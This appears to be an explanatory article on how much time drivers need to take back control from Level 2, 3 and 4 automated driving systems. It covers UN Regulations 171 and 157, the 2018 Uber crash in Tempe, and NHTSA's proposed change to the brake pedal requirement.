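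Recent experiments still mostly give people little time to take over. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* uses 4 and 5 seconds at speeds of 60 to 100 km/h, and *Highly automated driving* gives 8 seconds to people who may be reading. But *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studies people allowed to sleep in a seat that reclines to 45 degrees. The simulated car raises the backrest, prompts the person to take over, and stops if they have not done so within 30 seconds. At 30 m/s, it would travel 900 m in that time.

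### Level 2: noticing without a request

A driver using a Level 2 system has to notice its mistakes unprompted, because the system may never issue a takeover request. For example, a camera that fails to detect a stationary van will not trigger one.

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, changing the baseline from Level 3 to Level 2 automation shortens the mean takeover time from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds. This is consistent with Level 2 drivers being expected to watch the road. But the participants knew they were in an experiment, and the result does not show how often ordinary drivers stop watching after an hour of faultless automated steering.

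Even when a car requests a takeover, the request may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. One car issued the request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 30 m/s, a car travels 17 m and 14 m in those times. Hardly anyone can respond that fast to an unexpected tone, so drivers of these cars have to notice the problem before the request.

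Regulators therefore require such systems to check that the driver is paying attention. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply the UN rules. In its original version, it requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and ignores every warning must get these responses at the latest:

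| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | ask the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | tell the driver to take direct control | 390 m |
| 18 s | begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

The limits for driving with hands off the wheel are looser. The car must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds, or after up to 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must strengthen the prompt within another 10 seconds.

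At 30 m/s, a car covers 150 m in the five seconds a driver can look away before the first request. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs the same distance to stop. If the driver looks away 150 m from a stationary van that the system has missed, the car reaches the van just as the request is due. The regulation also requires automatic emergency braking, which may catch the error, but a sensor error that affects one system may also affect the other. Manufacturers can warn sooner, but more frequent requests would annoy drivers who only glance at a mirror or a map.

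A driver can also look at the road without taking it in. According to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind. A driver may count as attentive again after looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds, which is less than the 0.39 to 0.60 seconds people needed to detect and react to a hazard in the single-glance experiment. However, the regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away from the road.

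The regulation requires that the driver can still intervene safely when the system acts, including when a failure causes the action, allowing for a reaction time "as relevant to the situation". It gives no number, which avoids applying two seconds where it does not fit but leaves each manufacturer to justify a figure to the approval authority.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 testing Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the system to drive without help, but during the tests an operator had to watch the road and intervene when necessary, which in practice was the same job as a Level 2 driver's.

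In its report on the crash, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system kept changing its classification of her and recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

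The car still did not brake hard, because Uber's engineers had added a function called "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car alerted the operator at the start of that second. Green, on Visual Expert, puts the alert at the end of it, about 0.2 seconds before impact. A distracted person would not have had enough time to respond in either case.

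The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes and had been looking down towards a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the operator looked back at the road about 1 second before impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before impact. Steering within about a second of looking up is a quick reaction, and the delay came from looking away beforehand.

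The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Assuming it was travelling at that speed when it detected the emergency, it was then 21 m from her. If it had braked at once at 8 m/s², allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 26 km/h. The one-second delay removed nearly all of that reduction in speed.

The one-second delay had a legitimate purpose, since false braking endangers the driver behind. But it made sense only if the operator was already watching and could brake during that second.

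The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and also blamed Uber's weak safety management. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports. Green objects that the NTSB did not list the driving system as a contributing factor, although it misidentified the woman for more than four seconds and alerted the operator too late. The objection is fair as far as prevention goes, because Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. With braking that early, the operator's reaction time would hardly have mattered.

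### Level 3: at least ten seconds before the car stops itself

A Level 3 system allows the person to stop watching the road, so it must signal when they have to take back control. The 2023 version of UN Regulation 157 calls this signal a "transition demand". When the demand starts, the car must immediately suspend any entertainment on its own screens, and it must strengthen the demand within 4 seconds. If the person does not respond, the car must stop itself, but it normally may not begin that manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the demand started.

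The car must keep driving during those 10 seconds and still brake or swerve if a collision becomes imminent. The person's takeover time therefore determines whether they take over before the car begins to stop, not how much time is available to avoid a crash.

For a planned handover, such as at the end of a motorway, the car must demand that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop before that point. At 30 m/s, it covers 300 m in 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s², the highest rate the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, takes another 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m. The demand must therefore come at least 412.5 m before the end point, unless the car slows down earlier. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a lost load, the car only has to make the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

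Ten seconds is longer than the average takeover time in nearly all of the studies, and longer than the estimated 95th percentile of 7.8 seconds for older drivers who had been reading. The slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took so long that the car would have stopped before they took control. However, that person was under no time pressure and might have responded faster if the car had begun to vibrate after 4 seconds.

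Under the regulation, holding the wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the car can confirm that the person is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A person can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. A person can meet any of these conditions without understanding the scene, but they are stricter than the button press that ends the takeover time in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*.

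Someone who is asleep or in the back seat could not respond even in 10 seconds, so the car must check that the person is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the person unbuckles their seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

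The main exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. The car may then begin to stop at once and may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements. The person could have far less than 10 seconds to take over, and experiments that allow 2 to 5 seconds represent this situation best. In *Tunneled In*, for example, 30 people playing a game on a tablet abruptly lost automated control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve. *Tunneled In* reports that drivers with such tasks need more time to transition from automation.

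A car that stops in a motorway lane poses the same hazard as a broken-down van. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes as they stop, so that they can reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Systems limited to lower speeds may stop in their own lane, where the drivers behind have to react to the stationary car.

### Level 4: nobody to hand over to

A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state without help, so its safety does not depend on anyone's takeover time. Some of these vehicles have no driver's seat, but US braking standards require a control that a person works by hand or foot.

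In June 2026, NHTSA began the process of removing the manual brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to be driven by a human, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). Despite the article's title, the change is only proposed. Automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still need a brake pedal.

Vehicles without pedals would have to stop within the same distances as other vehicles, but testers would use a different method to apply the brakes. Because such a test begins when the vehicle receives the command to brake, it can show that the brakes work, but not that the system would have recognized the woman in Tempe in time. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real traffic.
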